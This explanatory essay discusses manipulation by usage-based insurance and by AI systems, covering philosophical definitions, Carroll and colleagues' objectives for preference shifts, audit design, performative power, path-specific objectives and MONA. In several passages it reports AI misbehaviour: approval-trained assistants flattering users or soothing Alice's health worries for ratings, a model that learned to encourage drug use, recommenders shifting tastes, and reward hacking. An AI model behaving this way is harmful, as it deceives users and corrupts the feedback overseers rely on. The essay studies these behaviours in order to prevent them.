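The participants were also confident that they could resist the devices, but less confident that other people could. Oliver said that he had not "enslaved himself" to his tracker, unlike colleagues who felt they had to meet their daily targets. Not everyone can be better than others at resisting influence, so feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. Tanninen and colleagues conclude that people work out their autonomy as they live with a device, rather than simply having or losing it when they sign a contract. A feature that once helped them can become intrusive. On this view, a programme that aims to change people should ask for their consent again after they have experienced it.

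These groups were small, and most of the policyholders in them had chosen this kind of insurance or something similar. The trackers also had little effect on what anyone paid. People may feel less free to refuse a tracker when the insurance is compulsory and the discount is large.

### When a discount becomes pressure

An offer adds an option without changing the existing ones, whereas pressure makes refusing worse than it was before. Insurers describe monitoring as a discount for drivers who accept it. Steinberg notes that they could equally describe it as a fee for drivers who refuse, though the word "discount" is more likely to attract people.

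Suppose 100 drivers each pay $500 a year, and half of them accept monitoring in return for $50 off. If the monitored drivers drive more safely and their claims fall by $50 each, the insurer can leave the ordinary price at $500. Those who refuse pay no more than before, so the discount is a real offer. But if nobody's driving changes, the insurer has to recover the money some other way, such as by raising the ordinary price to $525. Monitored drivers then pay $475 and the others pay $525. The difference is still $50, but half of it is now a charge for refusing.

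A rule that insurers may use the data only to lower premiums, as in New York, would not necessarily prevent this. It protects monitored drivers from paying more because of a bad score, but the insurer could still raise the ordinary price for everyone.

By this standard, the programme in Jin and Vasserman's study was mostly an offer, because the insurer did not add a surcharge for drivers who refused, and other companies sold ordinary cover. That could change if monitoring became the norm.

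Even a real offer can be hard to turn down. Suppose a 19-year-old needs a car to get to work, and the legally required insurance costs $4,000. A $1,000 discount for accepting a tracker may decide whether she can keep the job. Banning the tracker would not help her, because she would then pay the full $4,000. But her acceptance shows only that she needs the money, so the insurer shouldn't treat her signature as approval of it watching her drive or changing how she drives.

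## What separates legitimate influence from manipulation?

An insurer's discount that a 19-year-old can't afford to refuse may be unfair, but few people would call it manipulation. The insurer tells her what it wants and what it will pay. A chatbot that flatters her into dropping out of college does seem manipulative, even though it offers no money and makes no threats.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what sets it apart. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. In ordinary speech, calling an influence manipulative implies that something is wrong with how it works on a person, even if the results are good.

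### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it. The paper argues that the deepest harm is to autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so only experiments can show whether online manipulation reduces people's autonomy.

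Secrecy is an attractive test for manipulation because persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. Klenk explains in *(Online) Manipulation* that without secrecy, manipulation seems to disappear as a separate category. If people willingly go along with an open influence, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion.

Klenk nevertheless rejects the test, partly because of an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. During a stressful period she relapses, and he gets the job. This looks like manipulation, even though he never hid what he was after.

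*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defends the secrecy test. On its view, people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither description fits the colleague well. Her rival took away none of her options, so it is odd to say that he coerced her. Saying that he persuaded her leaves out that he chose his method because of her illness.

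Secrecy works better as a warning sign of manipulation than as a definition of it. Some philosophers suggest that a manipulator need only hide the intention behind an influence, but even that definition leaves out a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor the aim. People can't resist or consent to an influence they don't notice, but noticing it doesn't always protect them.

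### Influence that works through mistakes

Noggle first presented his own theory in a 1996 paper, where he argued that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. They may cause a false belief, undeserved guilt, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. On this account, a chatbot manipulates people if it tries to make them more confident that they are right in a quarrel than the facts justify, whether or not they notice the flattery.

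Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must regard the belief or emotion they try to induce as faulty. This matters for software because a language model that praises a bad business plan may have no opinion of the plan. If it has none, the praise counts as manipulation only if we judge the plan by its actual merits.

A related idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read strictly, this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages as films portray them, but a looser reading includes any appeal to feelings, such as gruesome photographs in a road safety campaign or a smart suit at a job interview. Judging an influence by whether it causes a mistake avoids both problems, because fear of a real danger is not a mistake.

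Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail are harder for Noggle's account to explain, since they needn't mislead anyone. In his 2025 book, he answers that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That accounts for Gorin's example, because the colleague knew she shouldn't drink. It doesn't account for every case of nagging, since a parent who buys the phone may have sensibly decided that a peaceful month is worth the money. Critics also doubt that the badness of mistakes explains why people often feel violated when they discover that someone has been playing on their guilt, because people don't feel violated when they get their sums wrong.

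### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk identifies manipulation by how people choose their methods of influence. Manipulators pick whatever works, without caring whether it shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he changed the word to "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan in great detail. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They don't choose stories for the reasons the stories give readers, though they aren't necessarily trying to make anyone believe something false.

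Klenk's account suits software better than most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps the ones that increase purchases. It has no plan to mislead anyone, but it could end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The algorithm can't manipulate anyone if manipulation requires human-style intent, but if no mental state is required, we need another way to exclude accidents. On Klenk's account, we can ask whether anything in the selection process favours methods that give people reasons. Alternatively, we could blame designers who took too little care to prevent the tricks.

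But nearly every system that maximises clicks or sales is indifferent in this sense. Suppose such a system finds that an accurate price comparison sells more insurance than any slogan. It would have used a lie instead if that sold better, but its customers still got the information they needed. Klenk could reply that the system is manipulative even when a particular message is harmless, because customers can't rely on the next one. That is a fair criticism of the system, but it doesn't establish which customers have grounds for complaint.

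The account may also miss some manipulation. Klenk borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Barnhill adds that the father thinks the guilt is appropriate. He believes he is giving his daughter a reason, so he isn't obviously indifferent to her reasons.

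### Doing without a precise definition

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped introduce the idea of nudges, doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept. In earlier work, which Franklin and colleagues cite, he called an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. According to the encyclopedia, his 2025 book proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that a rough definition is enough if it identifies the kinds governments should regulate. He applies it to AI, deepfakes, social pressure and "sludge", needless obstacles that discourage people from a choice, such as a form that makes it hard to cancel a subscription.

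A rough definition works well for the worst cases but poorly for borderline ones. A beep after a driver brakes hard prompts some reflection, but it may also train the driver much as a clicker trains a dog. Sunstein can answer that a law doesn't have to settle every borderline case to be useful, but people who design or use these systems still have to decide what to do in those cases.

Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself. On her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right, such as the right to privacy. This would make defining manipulation less urgent, but we would still have to identify the right infringed in each case. It is hard to say which right a chatbot infringes when it tells a user that they were justified in shouting at their sister.

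### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation by AI systems could use, and the problems with each. They don't settle on one definition.

Before releasing a system, developers can look for an incentive to influence people. But a system with that incentive may never act on it, and even an untrained system could produce manipulative output by chance.

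*Intent* means, roughly, that we can explain the behaviour as planning towards an objective. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed a test based on criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest condition to check, because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its internal calculations. But a definition of manipulation that left out intent would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying actions at random.

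*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Surveys are a poor measure of this because people may be wrong about how the system works, and asking whether it changed them encourages them to say yes.

Judging whether a system has harmed people requires a comparison. It makes more sense to compare them with how they would have changed without the system than with how they were at the start, because the second comparison counts every change as damage, even learning the news. But for a video feed, "without the system" could mean random videos, the newest videos, a rival's feed or no feed at all, and people might have become more extreme with any of these.

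The paper treats covertness as probably necessary for manipulation but doesn't settle what else is required. It rejects the cautious option of counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that teaches mathematics, for example, is useless unless it influences its students, and students can ask for that influence.

### Which Alice decides?

Whether an influence is harmful depends on whose standards are used to judge it, and the influence can change those standards. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 example, Alice asked her AI assistant to refuse her junk food, but it soothed her worries about her health instead. She is later grateful for this, though she would have called it manipulation when she made the request.

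Suppose the assistant has four options. Both Alices score each option over a year, and doing nothing scores zero. Only soothing turns the health-minded Alice into the contented one.

| What the assistant does | Health-minded Alice's score | Contented Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| Takes her orders without comment | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses to order fast food | 6 | −4 |
| Soothes her worries | −8 | 7 |
| Suggests healthy meals she likes, but refuses nothing | 3 | 1 |

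If the original Alice decides, the assistant should refuse to order fast food. If the Alice who exists at the end of the year decides, it should soothe her, because she would then rate that choice 7, whereas she would rate refusing 6 if it had refused. If the assistant must leave neither version of Alice worse off than she would be with no help, it should suggest healthy meals.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that answer the question in different ways:

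| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice at each moment | Any change that raises her later scores enough | Soothing pays if the contentment lasts |
| Final reward | Alice at the end, looking back | Any change she approves of afterwards | Rewards the system for creating an approving judge |
| Initial reward | Alice at the start | Whatever she wanted then | Ignores good reasons to change her mind |
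| Natural shifts reward | Alice as she would have been at each moment without the assistant | Satisfying changes of mind she would have had anyway | Gives no credit for helping her to develop further, and can still push her around |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how she develops | Help that leaves her wants and beliefs alone | Often permits little or nothing |
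| Myopic reward | Alice now, about the next step only | Anything that pleases her at once | Prevents long campaigns but not clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One Alice whom someone has chosen as correct, such as a calm, well-informed one | Whatever that Alice would want | Someone has to choose her |
| ParetoUD | Every Alice who could come to exist | Only what none of them thinks worse than inaction | Often permits nothing |

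Final reward gives a system the most freedom. A recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and this objective makes converting him worthwhile even if the system counts only one step. The usual way of training chatbots is similar, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can earn a better rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

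Ignoring the changed person's views doesn't reliably prevent harm either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Left alone, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. Under natural shifts reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, because the Derek who would have existed without its influence still wants to be a poet. The same happens under privileged reward if someone decides to trust the ambitious Derek's views.

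ParetoUD is one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability). A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from the cognitive state θ. The system must then choose a passing policy that can't be improved on for one self without making another worse off, while still passing. For Alice this selects the healthy meals. But if that option didn't exist, only inaction would pass, because the contented Alice objects to the refusals. She would never exist unless the assistant created her, yet she can stop it from doing what the real Alice asked. A rule meant to protect people from bad influence therefore gives a veto to selves that only bad influence might produce.

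Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that does very little or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory. For example, a friend who had promised to keep Alice off junk food would ask her why she had changed her mind, without needing any of the eight objectives.

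### Approval before and after

If people approve of a change before it happens, the change can't have caused their approval, but they may not foresee what it will be like. Afterwards they know what it is like, but the influence may have produced their approval.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users both before and after a system changes them. A social network could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. Later it could ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The researchers admit that this doesn't remove the need for judgement. The company may lose money by respecting the answers, and some wishes are ones nobody should help to fulfil.

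People also care how they came to change. Franklin and colleagues cite the argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it prevents people from correctly understanding why they have their preferences. It would therefore be better to explain to people how they were influenced before asking them what they think of the change. Drivers who learn that their insurer charged for hard braking so that they would keep their distance probably won't mind, because they already knew that. People who learn that an assistant calmed their fears about their diet because calm users gave it higher ratings may well feel used.

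This test can fail too, since the contented Alice might hear the whole story and still be grateful. Asking what she would think after calm, fully informed reflection doesn't settle the matter either. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life, so even choosing calm reflection as the standard depends on what a person values.

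When the earlier and later answers conflict, the size of the change should matter. If Alice wants a burger on her birthday, the assistant can remind her of her instruction and order the burger if she insists, because she risks little and can easily reverse the decision. But if it plans to spend months persuading her not to worry about her health, it should get her permission while she still worries. For changes that are large or hard to undo, approval both before and after is a reasonable minimum.

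### Five cases

The table compares the accounts on insurance and AI systems, under the assumption that the recommender is optimized only for clicks and the assistant is trained only for approval.

| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it work through mistakes? | Is it indifferent to reasons? | Would people endorse it before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in insurance with clear terms | No | No, a discount is a real reason | Mostly not, since feedback shows drivers what to improve | Probably, for changes they could foresee |
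| The same with a secret formula | Partly | Sometimes, when drivers guess wrongly | Yes, if the insurer doesn't care what they guess | In outline only |
| Driving data sold without the driver's knowledge | Yes, but the sale doesn't influence the driving | The sale doesn't, though the sign-up may have | The sale doesn't, though the sign-up may have been | No |
| A recommender that shifts tastes | Usually | Depends on the new taste | Yes | Nobody asked beforehand, and later approval may be a product of the shift |
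| An assistant trained on approval that learns to flatter | Often | Yes, if people become wrongly sure of themselves | Yes | Probably not beforehand, and later ratings prove little |

All the accounts accept the insurance with clear terms and object in some way to the flattering assistant, but they differ over the cases in between.

Whether the secret formula is manipulative depends on how much drivers need to know. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or whether it is operating at all, and that it is unclear which of these matters. The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study knew which habits counted but not how much each one counted. That seems no more manipulative than telling students an exam's topics but not its marking scheme. It would be different if the insurer said it was scoring safety but was secretly testing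 which drivers would accept a higher price.

Republican liberty, an idea that *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies, gives another reason to object to secrecy. It holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their choices at will and without having to answer for it, so a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes. By this standard, an insurer that could rewrite a secret formula whenever it liked would have too much power over its customers, even if it never misused that power. The insurer would have less power if customers could appeal their scores or switch to another insurer.

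The sale of driving data shows that a practice can be seriously wrong without being manipulative. Drivers who didn't know about the sale couldn't change their driving in response. If the FTC's allegations about General Motors are right, any manipulation happened at the dealership, where the screens led people to accept monitoring without realising it. The sale itself is better described as a breach of privacy and an exercise of the kind of unaccountable power that concerns Hamilton.

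The accounts differ most over the recommender. Suppose that, to get more clicks, it leads one viewer to love opera and another to believe that the moon landings were faked. On Noggle's account, only the second is manipulation, since loving opera is not a mistake. On Klenk's, the two cases are alike, because the system had no more regard for reasons in one than in the other. Klenk's account is more useful for judging the system, since an auditor can apply it without following every viewer. But to tell whether the system has wronged a particular viewer, we need to know what it led that viewer to believe or want, and whether the viewer endorses the change.

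### How far the insurance comparison goes

Insurers' influence on drivers looks legitimate partly because it is an easy case. Hardly anyone wants to crash, so the insurer and the driver share a goal, while viewers have no comparable wish to spend more minutes on a video site. The driver can also see the reward. Safer driving benefits pedestrians and other motorists too, but when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel, the other person may be worse off.

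The discount also changes a driver's options without changing how the driver chooses between them. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly distinguishes coercion, which interferes with people's options, from manipulation, which corrupts the way they reach decisions or form preferences. A discount does neither if drivers can realistically refuse it.

Monitoring programmes do use some psychology, though. Drivers in Delgado and colleagues' trial saw a running total of the money they had lost. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that deliberately choosing how to present a payment is harmless because a programme has to present it somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. The running total is easier to defend because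 it was accurate and drivers knew what the payments were for.

The comparison weakens further when software chooses the methods. Customers can find out roughly what to expect from a driving score that employees designed. A learning system may find methods that nobody had thought of, and so nobody could have described to customers. Suppose an insurer's software finds that anxious people drive more slowly and starts sending customers photographs of crashes before bedtime. Customers who agreed to a programme that would make them safer did not necessarily agree to receive these photographs.

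The most important difference is that a system may change the preferences people use to give or withdraw consent. A driver who has learnt to brake gently can still judge whether the discount is worth the bother, much as they did when they joined. Alice can't judge the assistant this way because it has removed the worry that would have made her object, and an option to leave doesn't protect people who can no longer want to use it.

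The insurance example therefore supports the view that people should at least know an AI system's aim in influencing them, see the incentive and be able to refuse. It offers little evidence that these conditions are enough when the system learns its own methods and can change what people want.

### Can good results excuse poor consent?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. In some settings, such as a bluff in a card game, manipulation may not be wrong at all. A common view is that it is usually wrong to some extent, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong.

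Manipulation is still objectionable when it benefits the person. If a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, a friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing overall, but finding an honest way to help would have been better. The same applies to milder cases. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out, instead of asking them to opt in, greatly increases registrations, largely because people leave the form as it is. Even if the policy is right, a campaign that persuaded as many people to register by giving them reasons would be better.

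Only the extra benefit over the best honest alternative therefore counts in favour of deception. Suppose an open monitoring programme would prevent nine crashes per 1,000 drivers and a deceptive one would prevent ten. The insurer can cite only one prevented crash per 1,000 drivers to justify the deception, because the open programme would have prevented the other nine. The case for secret scoring is even weaker, because it is unlikely to prevent any crashes.

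Protecting other road users can justify restricting drivers who don't agree, as speed limits do. But governments impose speed limits publicly, so drivers can see them, argue against them and vote for someone who would change them. A company that tricks its customers to protect pedestrians gives those customers no such chance. If monitoring saves enough lives to justify overriding drivers' refusal, that is an argument for requiring it openly by law, not for signing drivers up without their knowledge.

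## How can harmful influence on users be detected and limited?

An operator that wants to avoid manipulating its users, or a regulator that wants to prevent it, first has to find out whether a system changes people. The usual business figures can't show this, because they can rise when an operator serves its users better, attracts different users or changes the ones it has. The studies of drivers and university staff suggest how to distinguish these causes, and the same methods would work on a video feed or a chatbot.

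### Designing an audit

Suppose a video service tests a new recommender on 20,000 users who watch an average of 50 minutes a day. It gives a randomly chosen half the new recommender for three months, while the other half keep the old one. By the end, users with the new recommender average 60 minutes a day, and those with the old one still average 50.

The new recommender appears to raise average viewing by 20 per cent, from 50 to 60 minutes a day. But 2,000 of the 10,000 people who got it have left the service, and they had been watching only 20 minutes a day. If they are counted as zero, the average for the whole group is 48 minutes, slightly worse than under the old recommender. The 8,000 who stayed had already averaged 57.5 minutes before the trial, so the new recommender added only 2.5 minutes a day for each of them, and the other 7.5 minutes of the apparent rise are a selection effect,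 caused by lighter viewers leaving.

To find out whether the new recommender gained those 2.5 minutes by serving people or by changing them, the service can put everyone back on the old one and keep recording. If viewing falls to 57.5 minutes, the new recommender was probably better at meeting tastes people already had, or at holding their attention with tricks such as autoplay. If viewing stays at 60 minutes, some effect has lasted, but it may be in the viewers' accounts rather than in the viewers themselves. In the study of X, people who switched the algorithm on began following new accounts, so switching it off would not have restored their old feeds. Auditors can avoid this problem by giving both groups blank accounts and the same list of videos, then comparing what they choose.

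To judge whether the change did people any good, auditors need outcomes that the system doesn't optimise, such as the liability claims in Jin and Vasserman's study. A video service could check how well its viewers sleep or how many false stories they believe, since viewing time can't show whether they benefited. The auditors should choose these outcomes before the trial and keep them out of the system's training, so that nobody games them.

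Being watched can also change people. In the Pennsylvania driving trial, the app recorded the control group too, so comparing the groups cancelled out this effect but left its size unknown. An audit could measure the effect by adding a third group that nobody contacts until the end, and comparing the groups on records kept regardless of the trial, such as insurance claims.

Auditors can ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, and afterwards explain what changed and ask whether they approve. A randomised trial can help show whether the influence produced the approval. Auditors can describe the change to the control group and ask whether they would want it. Because the two groups were alike at the start, the control group's answers show roughly what the others would have said without the system's influence. If 80 per cent of the changed group approve and only 30 per cent of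 the control group would, much of the approval came with the change. That doesn't prove the control group right, because people who have changed may understand something the others don't, as when someone learns to love opera.

Audits need a lot of people to detect small effects. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift as large as the one on X (0.12 standard deviations), an audit needs about 1,100 people in each group. For a shift as small as the one from eight weeks of covert chatbot arguments (0.034), it needs about 13,600. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot shifts 2 per cent of its users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average moves by only 0.02, and an audit needs about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. Auditors can look separately at users they expect to be vulnerable, but Williams and colleagues' model targeted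 users based on clues that an auditor might never think to check.

It would also be wrong for auditors to assign people to a system they expect to be harmful. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the version already in use with a milder one.

### How far can an operator move its users?

An audit of this kind measures what one system does to people. Regulators may also want to know how much an operator could do if it tried. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power*:

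P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of (1/|U|) × Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of users, and F is the set of changes the operator could make to its system. For each user u, z(u) is what the investigator records now, such as minutes spent on political videos, and z_f(u) is what the investigator would record if the operator made change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. Performative power is therefore the average distance users would move under whichever change moves them most.

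For example, suppose four viewers each watch 30 minutes of political videos a day, and the operator can make one of two changes. The first would add 5 minutes for every viewer, so the average distance is 5 minutes. The second would add 20 minutes for two viewers and subtract 20 for the other two, so the average distance is 20 minutes. The operator's performative power is the larger of the two, 20 minutes, even though the second change leaves the group's average viewing time at 30 minutes.

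An experiment that compared group averages would miss the second change, and no experiment can test every possible change. Experiments therefore give only a minimum for performative power. But investigators can run them without knowing what the operator is trying to achieve or how its software works.

*Performative Power* also argues that an operator with little power over its users can gain little by steering them, so it might as well learn what they want from the data it has. In the paper's market model, power is greatest for a monopoly that can treat each user differently, and it can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. Competition also limited the insurer's power in Jin and Vasserman's study.

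Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in online search. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. The extension chose an arrangement at random for each search and took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for anyone to notice. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

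When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving that result down to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average.

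Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of a shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They assume that 80 per cent of the site's visitors come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the results page diverts about 53 per cent of these clicks, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's traffic. The 80 per cent is close to a figure in the European Commission's antitrust case over Google Shopping, but the 70 per cent is only an illustration.

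The experiment shows that outsiders can measure a platform's influence without its help. But the volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally, and the method assumes that how results are arranged in one search doesn't affect what someone does in the next. This assumption lets researchers show the same person many arrangements, but it also rules out any lasting change in that person. Google strongly influences what people click, partly because they trust it to put the best result first. To learn whether a search engine also changes what people believe or want, researchers would have to assign each person to one way of arranging results, instead of varying it from search to search, and follow them for months.

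### Penalising departures from "safe shifts"

Audits find harm after a system has started to influence people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers predict how a recommender will shift users' preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid suspicious shifts.

One method starts with records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. A neural network uses part of a user's history to estimate what the user will want next. An assumed rule for how people choose turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the records. Designers can then simulate a new recommender by having it recommend items, adding the predicted choice to the user's history, and repeating these steps as many times as they like.

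The next problem is deciding which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues instead list a few that they consider fairly safe, and treat large departures from them as a warning. One safe option is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they call a "natural" shift. The training objective then adds up three scores for each item the user chooses:

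engagement by current tastes + ν₁ × engagement by initial tastes + ν₂ × engagement by natural tastes

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the safe tastes count. Suppose a conspiracy video scores 8 with a converted viewer, but −2 by the viewer's initial tastes and −2 by the natural ones. If both weights are 1, its total is 4. A cooking video that scores 5 on all three gets 15, so the recommender no longer gains by converting the viewer.

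Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whom they had made more predictable, and so more engaged, if their tastes moved to certain places. The short-sighted recommenders maximised the score for the next choice, and the long-horizon ones used reinforcement learning to maximise the total:

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural tastes | Total |
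|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender trained only on engagement scored highest when judged by users' current tastes, but users would have disliked its choices if their tastes had not changed. Adding the other two scores to the training objective largely prevented this. The last two recommenders have the highest totals, as expected, because they were trained on that total. The loss of engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. This is a 30 per cent drop, which the paper calls slight but few companies would accept voluntarily.

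These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned model of the users, the results were similar, with totals of 15.52 for the one trained on all three scores and 3.36 for the one trained only on engagement. The learned model also ranked the recommenders correctly, so a designer could have used it to choose the right system. But it overestimated the scores of the harmful ones, so the designer would have underestimated their harm. For the long-horizon recommender in the table that trained only on engagement, it estimated a total of 8.91 instead of 6.33, and it gave positive scores by both kinds of safe tastes when the true scores were negative.

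With real people, nobody can look up their true tastes to check the model. The model also relies on assumptions about how people choose, and a new recommender may lead them into situations that the old records don't cover. Random recommendations are a strange standard for natural development, since hardly anyone discovers music or politics that way. The method also penalises good changes that aren't on the safe list. A teacher judged by this objective would lose points for getting a pupil to enjoy poems the pupil used to find boring.

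### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, proposes removing what a system gains from changing its users, instead of penalizing the change. The method divides the world into a part that the system may use to reach its goal and a *delicate* part, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political views are a good example of the delicate part, because few of us would trust a company to decide which views a recommender should encourage.

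An ordinary system chooses the action a with the highest expected reward U(a, Zₐ), where Zₐ is how the delicate part turns out after that action. The path-specific version instead maximises U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have turned out after some default action ā, such as a random recommendation. The system still gets credit for everything else its action achieves.

Suppose a viewer would click on two conspiracy videos this week and, after coming to believe them, on nine next week. The same viewer would click on five cooking videos each week. Ordinary training favours the conspiracy videos, by 11 clicks to 10. Path-specific training scores next week's videos by the tastes the viewer would have had anyway, so it favours the cooking videos, by 10 clicks to 4 (2 + 2).

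In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's riverside example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the long way round and 10 for the short path, which it can use only if it pushes a person into the water. The path-specific agent calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there. That value is 0, so it goes the long way. They also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and sometimes pushes the person in by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path. The method removes the agent's incentive to push the person in, but doesn't give it a reason to help them out of the water.

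They also tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where they treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommenders compete for loyal readers. When deciding which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if readers' interests had developed without its influence. Compared with ordinary training, interests drifted more slowly, the recommenders were about as accurate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

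But the drift did not stop, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations change them. A real case could be worse. If the viewer's original tastes led to six clicks a week on the conspiracy videos, those videos would beat the cooking videos by 12 to 10 even with no credit for converting the viewer, and they might still convert the viewer. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would not prevent this either, because it also depends on whether the unchanged viewer would like the videos. Both methods work against a system that makes people want something new, but they work much less well against one that keeps giving people what they already want until it harms them.

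The calculation also depends on what people would have become without the system. *Path-Specific Objectives* acknowledges that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the quantity its method needs. Designers have to add assumptions, which they can guarantee in a simulator but not with real people. They also have to make a moral choice about what counts as delicate.

### Looking less far ahead

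A simpler option is to shorten the horizon, though this also makes the system worse at useful planning. *MONA* (2025) tries to limit that loss by getting the foresight from an overseer. At each step the system receives

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. Training maximises only this one-step reward.

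Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about food today and collect good ratings for the next year. Long-horizon training credits today's message with all those ratings. MONA credits it with only today's rating plus the opinion of an overseer, who might be a dietitian. If the dietitian doesn't see how the message helps Alice, the later ratings can't make up for it. So the assistant has no reason to learn a long, obscure strategy whose individual steps the overseer wouldn't approve.

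The method was developed to address reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, but it deliberately leaves single-step reward hacking to other methods. This matters for chatbots because flattery raises the score immediately. Williams and colleagues' model learnt to encourage drug use when it was trained to optimise only one or two turns ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less.

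The choice of overseer also matters. If Alice gives the approval herself, the assistant can win it by soothing her. If the company replaces the dietitian with software that predicts next year's ratings, the assistant is again rewarded for its effects over a long horizon. The overseer has to judge whether the advice is good, and someone has to be paid to do that.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

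The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The law firm Freshfields notes that this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

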